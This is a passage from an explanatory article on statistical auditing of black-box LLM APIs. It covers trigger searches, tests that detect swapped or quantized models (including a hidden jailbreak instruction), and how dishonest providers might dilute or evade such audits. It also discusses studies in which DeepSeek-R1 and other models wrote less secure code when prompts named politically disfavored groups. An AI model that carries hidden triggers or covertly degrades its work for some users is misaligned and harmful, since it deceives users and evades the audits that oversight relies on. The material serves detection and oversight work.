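Testing a few paraphrases of the trigger can also strengthen the evidence. The chance that five versions of the trigger would all outrank 20 neutral edits at random is 1 in 53,130, because there are 53,130 ways to choose five edits from 25. This calculation assumes that, apart from referring to A, the five versions have no more in common than the neutral edits do. Five sentences that all contain A's name would violate this assumption, because one quirk in how the model handles the name could affect all of them.

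If only the exact name has an effect, the cause could be ordinary sensitivity to wording or a filter that looks for that name. A filter would still be hidden conditional logic, so the loss of the effect under paraphrase does not rule out hidden behavior. The tester can then place the name in many different sentences and compare the results with those for other names in the same positions.

She could also mention A once, three times and ten times, and see whether refusals increase. Longer insertions change more of the text, so she needs to compare each version with neutral edits of the same length. A difference in refusal rates that grows with the number of mentions supports the suspicion that A is a trigger, but a constant difference does not refute it, since a filter might respond fully to the first mention.

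She can also put the trigger in an unrelated task, such as converting a recipe to metric units for someone who works for A. If the chatbot refuses more often there too, reluctance to praise A is unlikely to be the explanation. If it does not, a rule might apply only to political requests, or there might have been a sensible reason for caution about the poem, such as a recent criminal conviction. The unrelated request should be about as long as the original, because Rauba and colleagues found that the effect of an edit is harder to detect in a longer prompt. A trigger in a long recipe could therefore seem harmless only because the test had too little statistical power.

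## Comparing a service with a reference copy and with its own past

A tester can look for odd behavior in a service without a theory about what triggers it if she has a reference copy, which is a copy of the model that she trusts. She sends the same requests to both and looks for differences. Software engineers call this differential testing, and William McKeeman described it in 1998 for compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Two compilers for the same language should usually produce programs that give the same results, so if the results differ, at least one compiler probably has a bug.

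Two unaltered copies of a language model will give different answers because both sample at random, so the tester has to compare their output distributions. The comparison can reveal something the provider added or replaced, such as a hidden instruction or a cheaper model. It can't reveal a rule that the developer trained into the weights, since the reference copy would follow the same rule. It will also miss a provider's rule about politician A if none of the tester's prompts mention A.

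### Maximum Mean Discrepancy

Many companies sell access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama through an endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests. A provider can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, and customers may never learn of it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed checking for this by comparing the endpoint's answers with those of a reference copy. Their measure of the difference is the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD):

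MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference copy, and z and z′ are two answers from the service, all to the same prompt. The kernel k measures how similar two answers are. The formula adds the average similarities within the two groups and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

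Suppose k is 1 when two responses are both refusals or both answers, and 0 otherwise. If the reference copy refuses half the time and the service always refuses, the MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Rauba and colleagues' method can miss this change because it leaves out the second term.

For longer texts, Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. This is crude, but a kernel that counted only identical answers would rarely have any to count in a small sample. The test can't detect every difference, because two distributions can have the same mix of characters at each position and still combine them differently. A permutation test on the answers then gives the p-value.

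In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical signature in their word choice. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Power also fell when the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, as a tester must when a service returns only text. Even then, the test nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, except for close relatives such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, where its power was about 75%.

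In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, serving four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference copy, at a threshold of 0.01, in at least five of ten repeated tests. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Chance alone would probably have produced no failures.

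Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference copy as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was, and the Perplexity version's answers seemed less varied. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

### Ranks that should be uniform

A provider who notices the same prompt arriving ten times might guess that someone is testing the service and send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid the repetition by doing most of the sampling on the reference copy:

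1. Send the service 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and collect 100 answers to each prompt from the reference copy.
2. Score every answer by how surprising the reference copy finds it. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
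3. For each prompt, calculate r = (L + U·T)/100, where L is the number of reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, T is the number that tie with it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Test whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers. About ten of the 100 values should then fall in each tenth of the range. If the service runs a model that often picks words the reference copy finds unlikely, they will bunch near 1. The test sorts the n values and adds up their squared distances from evenly spaced points:

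ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

Zhu and colleagues simulated dishonest providers who sent between 0% and 100% of their requests to a different version of the model, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test with a 5% false positive rate and no ability to detect the substitution would score 0.05.

| What the provider substitutes | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
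| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 2 9B with a hidden jailbreak instruction | 0.888 | 0.757 |

The rank test is better at finding 4-bit versions and hidden instructions, but both tests are close to useless against 8-bit versions.

On real services, both tests flagged the Llama endpoints of Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials. On Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint, MMD reported a difference in every trial, but the rank test did so in only 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character one place to the left and misaligned MMD's position-by-position comparison. Once the researchers restored the space, MMD reported a difference in 21% of trials.

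### Replaying the service's random choices

Both of these tests treat sampling noise as something to average out. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of it by using the same random numbers as the service. Common serving software picks a token by adding a random number gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature τ, to each token's score uᵢ and taking the token with the highest total:

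zᵢ = uᵢ + τgᵢ.

The seed determines the random numbers. A tester who knows the seed and has the weights can feed the service's answer into her own copy and work out which token the copy would have picked at each position. The margin is the total for her copy's choice minus the total for the service's choice, so it is zero when the two choices match.

When the service is honest, it and her copy agree on more than 98% of tokens. The remaining disagreements come from rounding, which can change the winner when two tokens have nearly equal totals, so the margin between those totals is usually small. Suppose her copy gives "Queens" a total of 7.31 and "New York City" 7.29. If the service wrote "New York City", the margin of 0.02 gives her no reason for suspicion. A margin of 5 would be hard to explain by rounding. She caps extreme margins so that a few can't dominate the average, averages the margins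 over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from honest setups on different chips.

With about 300 tokens, DiFR almost perfectly separated 4-bit versions of a model from unaltered ones. Detecting subtler changes took a few thousand tokens. The tester's copy reads each answer only once, whereas the rank test needs 100 new answers per prompt. DiFR is also harder to evade than a method that checks only how probable the tokens are on average. In one experiment, the researchers adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched that of the unaltered model. The simpler check then did little better than guessing, while DiFR still worked.

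DiFR is less effective when honest setups differ a lot from each other. For Qwen3-30B, switching to Hugging Face's software produced margins about as large as a mild form of quantization did. The researchers left that setup out of their main baseline, which was a judgment about how much difference a customer should tolerate. Even without it, the standard version of DiFR couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for this model when the remaining setups were pooled.

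Few commercial services let customers control the seed in a way they can replicate. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to match, so anyone with the weights can use the method. However, a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model at that setting and a different one at other settings. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five Llama 3.1 8B services at temperature zero, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the full model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra wrapped the user's message in an older template with an older built-in instruction, which probably explains much of their difference.

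These later audits show that the problem also affects models other than Llama, but they are much smaller than the 2024 audit and cover different endpoints, so they don't show whether the share of unfaithful services has risen or fallen. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Some of those companies reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference on a rough measure of how the model used external tools.

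### A test for resellers of closed models

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of GPT or Claude, but a customer who buys access through a reseller can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose at random from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colors. Models pick some items more often than others, and which items they favor differs from model to model.

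The test uses five such questions. The auditor asks the official endpoint each one 1,000 times and stores the counts, then asks the reseller each one 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the counts for each question, and a formula called the Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The formula gives most weight to small p-values. If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5 each, the combined p-value is 0.005. A plain average would be 0.40 and would hide the one informative question.

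The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even in the hardest case, where Tencent's Hy3 stood in for GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models whose costs they calculated, one audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and collecting the reference answers cost less than a dollar.

The test often raises an alarm when the model is genuine and only its settings have changed. Small changes, such as a neutral instruction or a different length limit, triggered alarms in up to 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. For DeepSeek Flash, telling the model to answer directly or in lowercase triggered an alarm at least 99% of the time. An alarm shows that the reseller's service behaves differently from the official one, which may matter to the customer, but it doesn't prove that the reseller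 swapped the model. A reseller could also learn to recognize the test, because it repeatedly asks for a random letter.

| Test | What the tester needs | Data from the service | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Answers from a reference copy | 200 to 250 answers, under $1 | Most model swaps, many quantized or watermarked versions |
| Rank test | The weights | 100 answers, one per prompt | Hidden instructions, many 4-bit versions |
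| DiFR | The weights, and the seed or temperature zero | About 300 tokens for 4-bit versions, thousands for subtler changes | Quantization, wrong settings, sampling bugs |
| Reseller test | A trusted endpoint | 250 very short answers, under $0.05 | Nearly all full swaps among 16 models |

### Partial substitution and innocent differences

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, argue that tests on text alone can't catch a provider determined to cheat. When they used MMD to look for 8-bit versions of smaller models, its power was usually close to 5%, the same as its false positive rate. It did better on larger models, but its power fell back to about 5% when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the 8-bit version.

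Dilution works so well because MMD is a squared distance. If a provider sends a share q of requests to another model, the MMD is q² times what it would be for a full swap. At 20% it is only 4% as large, so the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers for the same power. An audit costs less than a dollar, so she could probably afford that, but a provider might notice thousands of repeated prompts.

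DiFR may avoid the dilution problem, at least for crude substitutions. If 300 tokens are enough to recognize a 4-bit model, a tester can judge long answers one at a time instead of averaging over a mixture. Miao and colleagues try to estimate the share of substituted answers by finding the mixture of two known models that best fits the reseller's answers. In simulations with an even mixture, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question, and by less than 2 points with 500. The simulations assume that the reseller chooses which requests to substitute at random. A reseller who substitutes only on long or difficult requests would pass, because the test questions are short and easy.

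Cai and colleagues also object that such comparisons can wrongly flag honest services. They compared several services' answers with answers from their own copies of two models at temperature zero, and the outputs never matched exactly across 100 requests. They also point to the large MMD values that Gao and colleagues measured between reputable providers, and conclude that differences in serving software can produce false results.

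Such a result is correct if the test was for any difference at all, because the software did change the output distribution. It is a false positive only if the tester treats it as evidence of cheating. To avoid this mistake, the tester can build a baseline from several honest setups, as Karvonen and colleagues do, using them in the same way as neutral edits.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the system's output speed by less than 3%. This certification would settle the question much better than any statistical test, but only if the provider agrees to it.

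### Betting against "no change"

Without a reference copy, a tester can compare a service's answers with its own earlier ones. The tester then has to check repeatedly, which ordinary tests do not account for. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test repeated after every new observation raised a false alarm in 67% or 75% of unchanged data streams, depending on the dataset.

A sequential test based on e-values avoids this. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It is easiest to understand as the result of a bet. Suppose a chatbot has always refused a request 30% of the time, and a tester suspects that the rate has risen to 50%. She starts with an imaginary dollar. After each refusal she multiplies her money by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and after each answer by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If the rate is still 30%, the average multiplier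 is 0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 0.71 = 1, so she can't expect to make money. If the rate is 50%, her money tends to grow, and it takes roughly 34 runs to reach $20.

If nothing has changed, the probability that her money ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, no matter how long she plays. This follows from Ville's inequality. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains the general rule that setting the alarm threshold at 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below α.

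In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), a program uses past observations to set the next bet, so the tester doesn't have to guess the new refusal rate in advance.

Quiet periods are a bigger problem because her money typically shrinks by about 8% per run while the refusal rate stays at 30%. After 100 such runs she would have less than a tenth of a cent, and if the rate then rose to 50%, she would need about 130 runs instead of 34 to reach $20. She can start new bets at regular intervals, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm, so she has to raise the threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay as the basic one in detecting change.

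### Fingerprinting an endpoint every few hours

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use e-values in a program that monitors commercial endpoints. Every few hours, the program sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the first token of each response into a list of numbers. These lists together form a fingerprint. The program compares each new fingerprint with a baseline using energy distance, which resembles MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. A permutation test gives a p-value, which the program adds to the evidence so far. When the evidence passes a threshold, the program records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

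The researchers tested the program on a model they hosted themselves. It detected a change of model family, model version, serving software or quantization at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 hourly fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because no single one gave enough evidence. Leshin and colleagues reported no false alarms, although the trial was small.

On real services, the results for Kimi K2 in November 2025 ranged from no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint to an alarm at nearly every fingerprint at DeepInfra. In December, the program flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

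Constant alarms like DeepInfra's are hard to interpret. The permutation test treats the 800 requests as independent, but they usually arrive within ten minutes and may all reach the same few machines. If the machines vary from hour to hour, the design effect will make every fingerprint differ from the baseline even though the service as a whole has not changed. A tester could check for this by spreading the requests for each fingerprint over a whole day.

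Cheaper monitors need much less output. Some services return the probabilities behind each token, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that sends the letter "x" and tracks the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of additional training. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes, roughly one per endpoint per year among the providers where they found any. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities.

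*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied at temperature zero. Even a tiny change in the model tends to break the tie, so three short answers a day can be enough to detect it. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

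A monitor this sensitive will also detect changes that no user would notice, but it will usually miss a new rule that affects only certain requests, because the prompt "x" does not trigger the rule. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. To see the effect of an instruction about one political topic, a tester should include that topic in her fixed set of prompts.

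### What monitoring could have shown about Claude

A sampling bug that went undetected for weeks was one of the three serving faults behind Claude's erratic answers in August and September 2025. It prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

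The DiFR paper tested whether its method could catch such a fault by simulating a milder bug that made 1% of tokens a random pick from the top few candidates. DiFR found the bug easily in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B, averaging the margins missed the bug when it picked between the top two tokens, but counting only the rare, very large margins detected it with 10,000 tokens. Anthropic could run such a check on Claude, but an outsider would need the weights.

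An outsider with a record of past answers could have looked for the symptom instead. Suppose none of her 3,000 earlier answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, but three of 1,000 new ones did. If the service had not changed, all three would fall among the new answers only about one time in 64. She would need to confirm the result on fresh runs, since the complaints had told her what to look for.

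Users who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 were right that something was wrong, as Anthropic's later account of its three engineering mistakes made clear. But a benchmark result that seemed to support them was very weak evidence of a decline. Claude's score fell from 83.3% to 68.3% between two runs that used different sets of tasks. If a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, the same model will score 83.3% on a set in which five-sixths of the tasks are easy and 68.3% on one in which slightly fewer than half are. Finding this flaw removed one argument for the complaint, but it did not show that the tool was working properly.

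A sound comparison would have run the same large set of tasks before and after the change. If Claude Code solved 70% of tasks and the true decline was 5 percentage points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,380 independent runs in each period. At 50 runs a day, that is four weeks on each side of the change. Comparing results task by task would shorten the test, but a small decline could still have lasted for weeks before an outsider could prove it.

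She would also have had to test Claude Code itself. All three mistakes were in that tool, so fingerprints of the underlying model's endpoint would probably not have detected them. Even daily runs through Claude Code would have missed the idle-session bug of March 26 if each task began in a fresh session.

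## Searching for a trigger that nobody has named

Comparing requests about politician A with requests about politician B works only if the tester already suspects the name. Often she has the impression that a service handles some requests worse than others but doesn't know which feature of the requests matters. She can try many candidates, but a significant result for one of them is much weaker evidence than the same result for a single candidate chosen in advance. If she tries 121 phrases that have no effect and tests each at the 5% threshold, she should expect about six false positives (121 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.8%.

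### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 121 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/121, or about 0.0004, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. The Holm-Bonferroni method gives the same guarantee and misses slightly fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/121, the next with 0.05/120 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

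Standards this strict suit a public accusation, but someone who only wants a list of leads may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results she reports. To use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, she sorts her p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/121. She finds the largest k that passes and reports the results with the k smallest p-values. If her smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0011 and 0.0015, and the rest are too large to pass, she can report one trigger under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. If the tests are independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%.

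Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power. Distinguishing a 20% refusal rate from a 30% rate with 80% power takes 293 runs per arm at the usual significance threshold, but about 715 at the Bonferroni threshold for 121 tests. Testing every phrase to that standard would take about 87,000 runs.

Searching on one set of runs and confirming on another takes fewer runs. The tester could send 200 runs for each phrase, keep the ten phrases with the most refusals, and test those ten on fresh runs against a threshold of 0.05/10, which takes about 500 runs per arm. This takes about 30,000 runs in total and is nearly as likely to find a phrase that raises the rate from 20% to 30%. She must not add the search runs to the confirmation runs, because she kept those phrases for their high refusal rates in the search, and rates selected that way tend to be too high (the winner's curse).

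### The DeepSeek code study

The number 121 comes from a search described in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The US security firm looked for phrases that made DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, write less secure code. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas such as databases and cryptography, and added phrases like "for a financial institution" and "based in Taiwan" to the model's standing instructions. They sent each task five times with each of 121 configurations, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second language model graded the code. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

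With no added phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable. For "an industrial control system based in Tibet", the figure was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. But it gives no p-values, and the only rate in its post for code requested with an added phrase is the one for the Tibetan control system. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a column on the website Lawfare, suspected cherry-picking for this reason and assumed that the results for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the rest of Tibet were less striking.

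The published percentages allow a rough significance check, which is not CrowdStrike's own calculation. CrowdStrike does not state how many runs produced the 27.2%, but the design implies 50 × 5 = 250, and 68 flawed programs out of 250 is exactly 27.2%. If the baseline also used 250 runs, the p-value is about 0.03. That would be significant for a phrase chosen in advance, but it is far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0004. Both arms used the same 50 tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably give a smaller p-value. For example, if half the variance lay between tasks, the p-value would be about 0.002, which is still above the threshold.

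Even this comparison overstates the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the phrase also mentions an industrial control system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post article on CrowdStrike's research, which put the rate for industrial control systems in general at 22.8%. If both figures come from the same data and rest on 250 runs each, mentioning Tibet adds only 4.4 percentage points, and the p-value is about 0.26.

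The largest published gap is for the Islamic State militant group. DeepSeek-R1 wrote flawed code for the group's control systems 42.1% of the time, but it refused 61% of requests on the group's behalf, so this figure may rest on only about 100 programs. If so, the difference from the 22.8% rate would still have a p-value of about 0.0003, just below the Bonferroni threshold. However, the tasks the model agreed to do may not be typical of all 50. The result is also poor evidence of a specifically Chinese bias, since Western models won't help the Islamic State either.

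The refusals are much stronger evidence than the flaws. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. With 250 runs, a gap that large would remain statistically significant after correcting for any realistic number of tests.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behavior on others. Training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that association may affect its code. In the article that Slashdot quotes, a CrowdStrike executive and other experts also mention two other possible explanations, deliberate sabotage under government orders and training data that contains lower-quality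 code from places like Tibet.

These explanations all assume that the effect is real. A pattern across related triggers would be better evidence of that than any single rate. CrowdStrike's lists of phrases fit a design in which 13 named organizations appeared alone and 12 other contexts each appeared with nine regions or groups, which makes 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 combinations. The 12 include having no context, and the nine include having no region or group. "Tibet" would then appear in 3,000 runs, and another 3,000 would have the same contexts and no region or group. If Tibet raised the rate of flawed code by an average of 4.4 percentage points across the 12 contexts, the p-value would be about 0.00003. If it raised the rate in all 12, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 4,096.

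CrowdStrike has the data to check both. But neither check would show whether "Tibet" has more effect than an ordinary place name, because every item on the list of regions and groups except the USA is either politically sensitive in China or a militant group. A few neutral edits, such as "based in Portugal", would have helped.

*What's in America's Code?*, by the US consultancy Booz Allen, later used the same template with four neutral phrases, including "for a local restaurant". It reports that three of the four Chinese models in the study wrote more vulnerable code when the client was the US government, one of them with 130% more vulnerabilities, while the one American model did not. Because of refusals, the researchers could score only 1,016 of their 3,389 runs, an average of fewer than eight for each pairing of the five models with the 27 triggers. By contrast, DeepSeek wrote its most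 secure code for American clients in CrowdStrike's test, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The two studies therefore don't support a single rule for all Chinese models.

A third study is closer to a confirmation, because it tested a trigger that the earlier work had suggested. The model was Qwen3-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that apps the model wrote for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps it wrote for a Chinese one. The rates were 70% and 59%, according to 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, an article on a Japanese security news site. Telling these rates apart with 80% power takes about 300 apps in each group. Luria's employer, Hirundo, has a commercial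 interest in the result, because it offers a modified version of the model that it says fixes the problem.

### Halving the input

A tester who has one request that often goes wrong can search its text for the trigger. Suppose a chatbot refuses a 64-sentence request half the time, but refuses similar requests only 10% of the time.

1. She makes two versions of the request. Each keeps one half of the sentences and replaces the other half with neutral text of the same length.
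2. She sends each version 20 times in shuffled order, and keeps the half that draws more refusals.
3. She splits that half in two and repeats the process until one sentence is left.

This search takes six rounds and 240 runs, while testing each of the 64 sentences 20 times would take 1,280. If a single sentence causes the whole effect, the search will pick the wrong one less than 2% of the time. She should still confirm the result on fresh runs, because the search always picks a sentence, even if the original refusals were due to chance.

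Halving fails if the trigger is a combination of two sentences and the split separates them, because neither half alone will produce extra refusals. Software testers handle this with delta debugging. They divide the input into smaller pieces, such as eighths, remove one piece at a time from the full text, and permanently drop any piece whose removal makes no difference. If both halves produce extra refusals, there may be two triggers, and the investigator has to search both halves.

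### Varying many features at once

If the suspected triggers are facts about the user or the setting, a factorial design can test them together. For six features that can each be present or absent, the tester sends all 2⁶ = 64 combinations ten times each, so each feature is present in 320 runs and absent in 320. Every run contributes to all six comparisons. Testing the features one at a time against a shared control group, with 320 runs per arm, would take 7 × 320 = 2,240 runs instead of 640.

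A factorial design can also reveal an interaction, where one feature changes the effect of another. The published rates for DeepSeek-R1 fill three of the four cells in the smallest possible design:

| | No region | Tibet |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 19% | Not published |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 27.2% |

If the missing rate were about 23%, Tibet would add roughly four points in both rows. If it were 19%, Tibet would matter only for industrial control systems. The missing rate is one of the numbers Uren complained about not having. Interactions are hard to measure, however, and with 250 runs per cell, an interaction would have to be about 15 points for the test to have 80% power.

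With dozens of features, there are too many combinations to try. The tester can instead include each feature at random in each run and fit a regression,

y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where y is the outcome, xⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if not, and the weight wⱼ estimates how much the feature changes the outcome. Ordinary regression needs more runs than features. A method called Lasso penalizes large weights in a way that sets most of them to exactly zero, so it can manage with fewer runs if only a few features matter. The number of runs it needs grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of features that matter and d the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 therefore only doubles it.

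### XRay and Sunlight

Auditors of online advertising used this kind of random assignment to find out which of a user's emails attracted a particular ad. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that copies random subsets of the emails into extra accounts and records which accounts see the ad.

In the ideal case, an ad appears in every account that contains the email it targets, and in no others. If each email has a 50% chance of being in each account, an unrelated email has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching the ad's pattern across 15 accounts. With 1,000 emails, the chance that any unrelated one matches is about 3%. Each extra account halves this chance, so one more account is enough to offset a doubling of the number of emails.

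Real ads don't always appear when they should. XRay therefore calculates how probable the observations would be if the ad targeted a given email:

P = p_in^a × (1 − p_in)^b × p_out^c × (1 − p_out)^d.

Here p_in is the probability that an account with the email sees the ad, and p_out is the probability for an account without it. Of the accounts with the email, a saw the ad and b did not. Of the accounts without it, c saw the ad and d did not. The program also calculates the probability of these observations for an untargeted ad, which appears in every account with the same probability. It starts with 0.7 for p_in, 0.01 for p_out and 0.1 for an untargeted ad, and adjusts these values as it learns. Suppose seven of ten accounts with an email see the ad, and none of ten without it do. At the starting values, this result is about 79,000 times as probable if the ad targets the email as if it is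 untargeted.

In tests on Gmail, the number of accounts XRay needed rose only from 8 to 21 as the number of emails rose from 2 to 51. In an experiment with 20 emails, XRay found 109 of the 121 targeted ads. The researchers had to judge for themselves which Gmail ads were targeted, but Amazon and YouTube explain their recommendations. On those two services, XRay also found over 90% of the true connections, and over 90% of the connections it reported were correct.

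When the Amazon wish lists contained several products of the same type, XRay found only 30% of the connections, because related recommendations appeared in accounts that had no single product in common. Putting similar products in the same accounts raised the share to 93%. Likewise, a tester who suspects that a topic is the trigger should group terms such as "Tibet", "Lhasa" and "Dalai Lama" as one candidate.

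XRay gives no p-value for an individual finding. *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015) added a confirmation step separate from the search. It divides the accounts at random into two sets. On the first set, it uses a regression similar to Lasso to propose which emails explain each ad. It tests these proposals on the second set and then corrects for the number of tests. The default correction is Benjamini-Yekutieli, which is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg and remains valid however the tests are correlated.

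The p-values are easy to calculate because the researchers assigned the emails themselves. In a test where each email has a 20% chance of being in each account, if an ad appears in three accounts and all three contain a certain email, the p-value is 0.2³ = 0.008. This is the lowest possible value for three accounts, and it would rarely remain significant after correction for hundreds of tests. If the ad appears in ten accounts and all ten contain the email, the p-value is about one in ten million.

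| | XRay | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: reported connections that were correct | 81% | 100% |
| Amazon: true connections found | 78% | 46% |
| YouTube: reported connections that were correct | 93% | 100% |
| YouTube: true connections found | 68% | 52% |

Sunlight reported no false connections in these tests, but it missed about half of the true ones. It therefore suits someone who intends to publish names better than someone who is still collecting leads.

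In their main experiment, Lecuyer and colleagues placed more than 300 emails in 119 Gmail accounts and collected 19,543 different ads over 33 days in late 2014. They classified 2,890 of the ads as targeted. Some of these ads were aimed at emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or debt, which appeared to contradict a Google help page. As with AdFisher, the experiment could not show whether Google or the advertisers had intended this targeting.

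They also found that a less selective search can end up with fewer confirmed results. On one day's Gmail data, one of XRay's methods proposed 3,282 connections, of which 836 had p-values below 0.05. The regression proposed 928, of which 486 were below 0.05. Yet after the Holm-Bonferroni correction, the regression had 80% more significant results, because it had proposed far fewer weak connections, which made the correction milder.

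The same approach would work for a chatbot. A tester could write 200 short facts about an imaginary user and give each one a 20% chance of appearing in each run. In 500 runs, each fact would appear about 100 times, and one that raised the refusal rate from 10% to 50% would be easy to find. A trigger that required two facts together would be much harder to find, since both would appear in only about 20 runs.

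### Triggers that rarely occur

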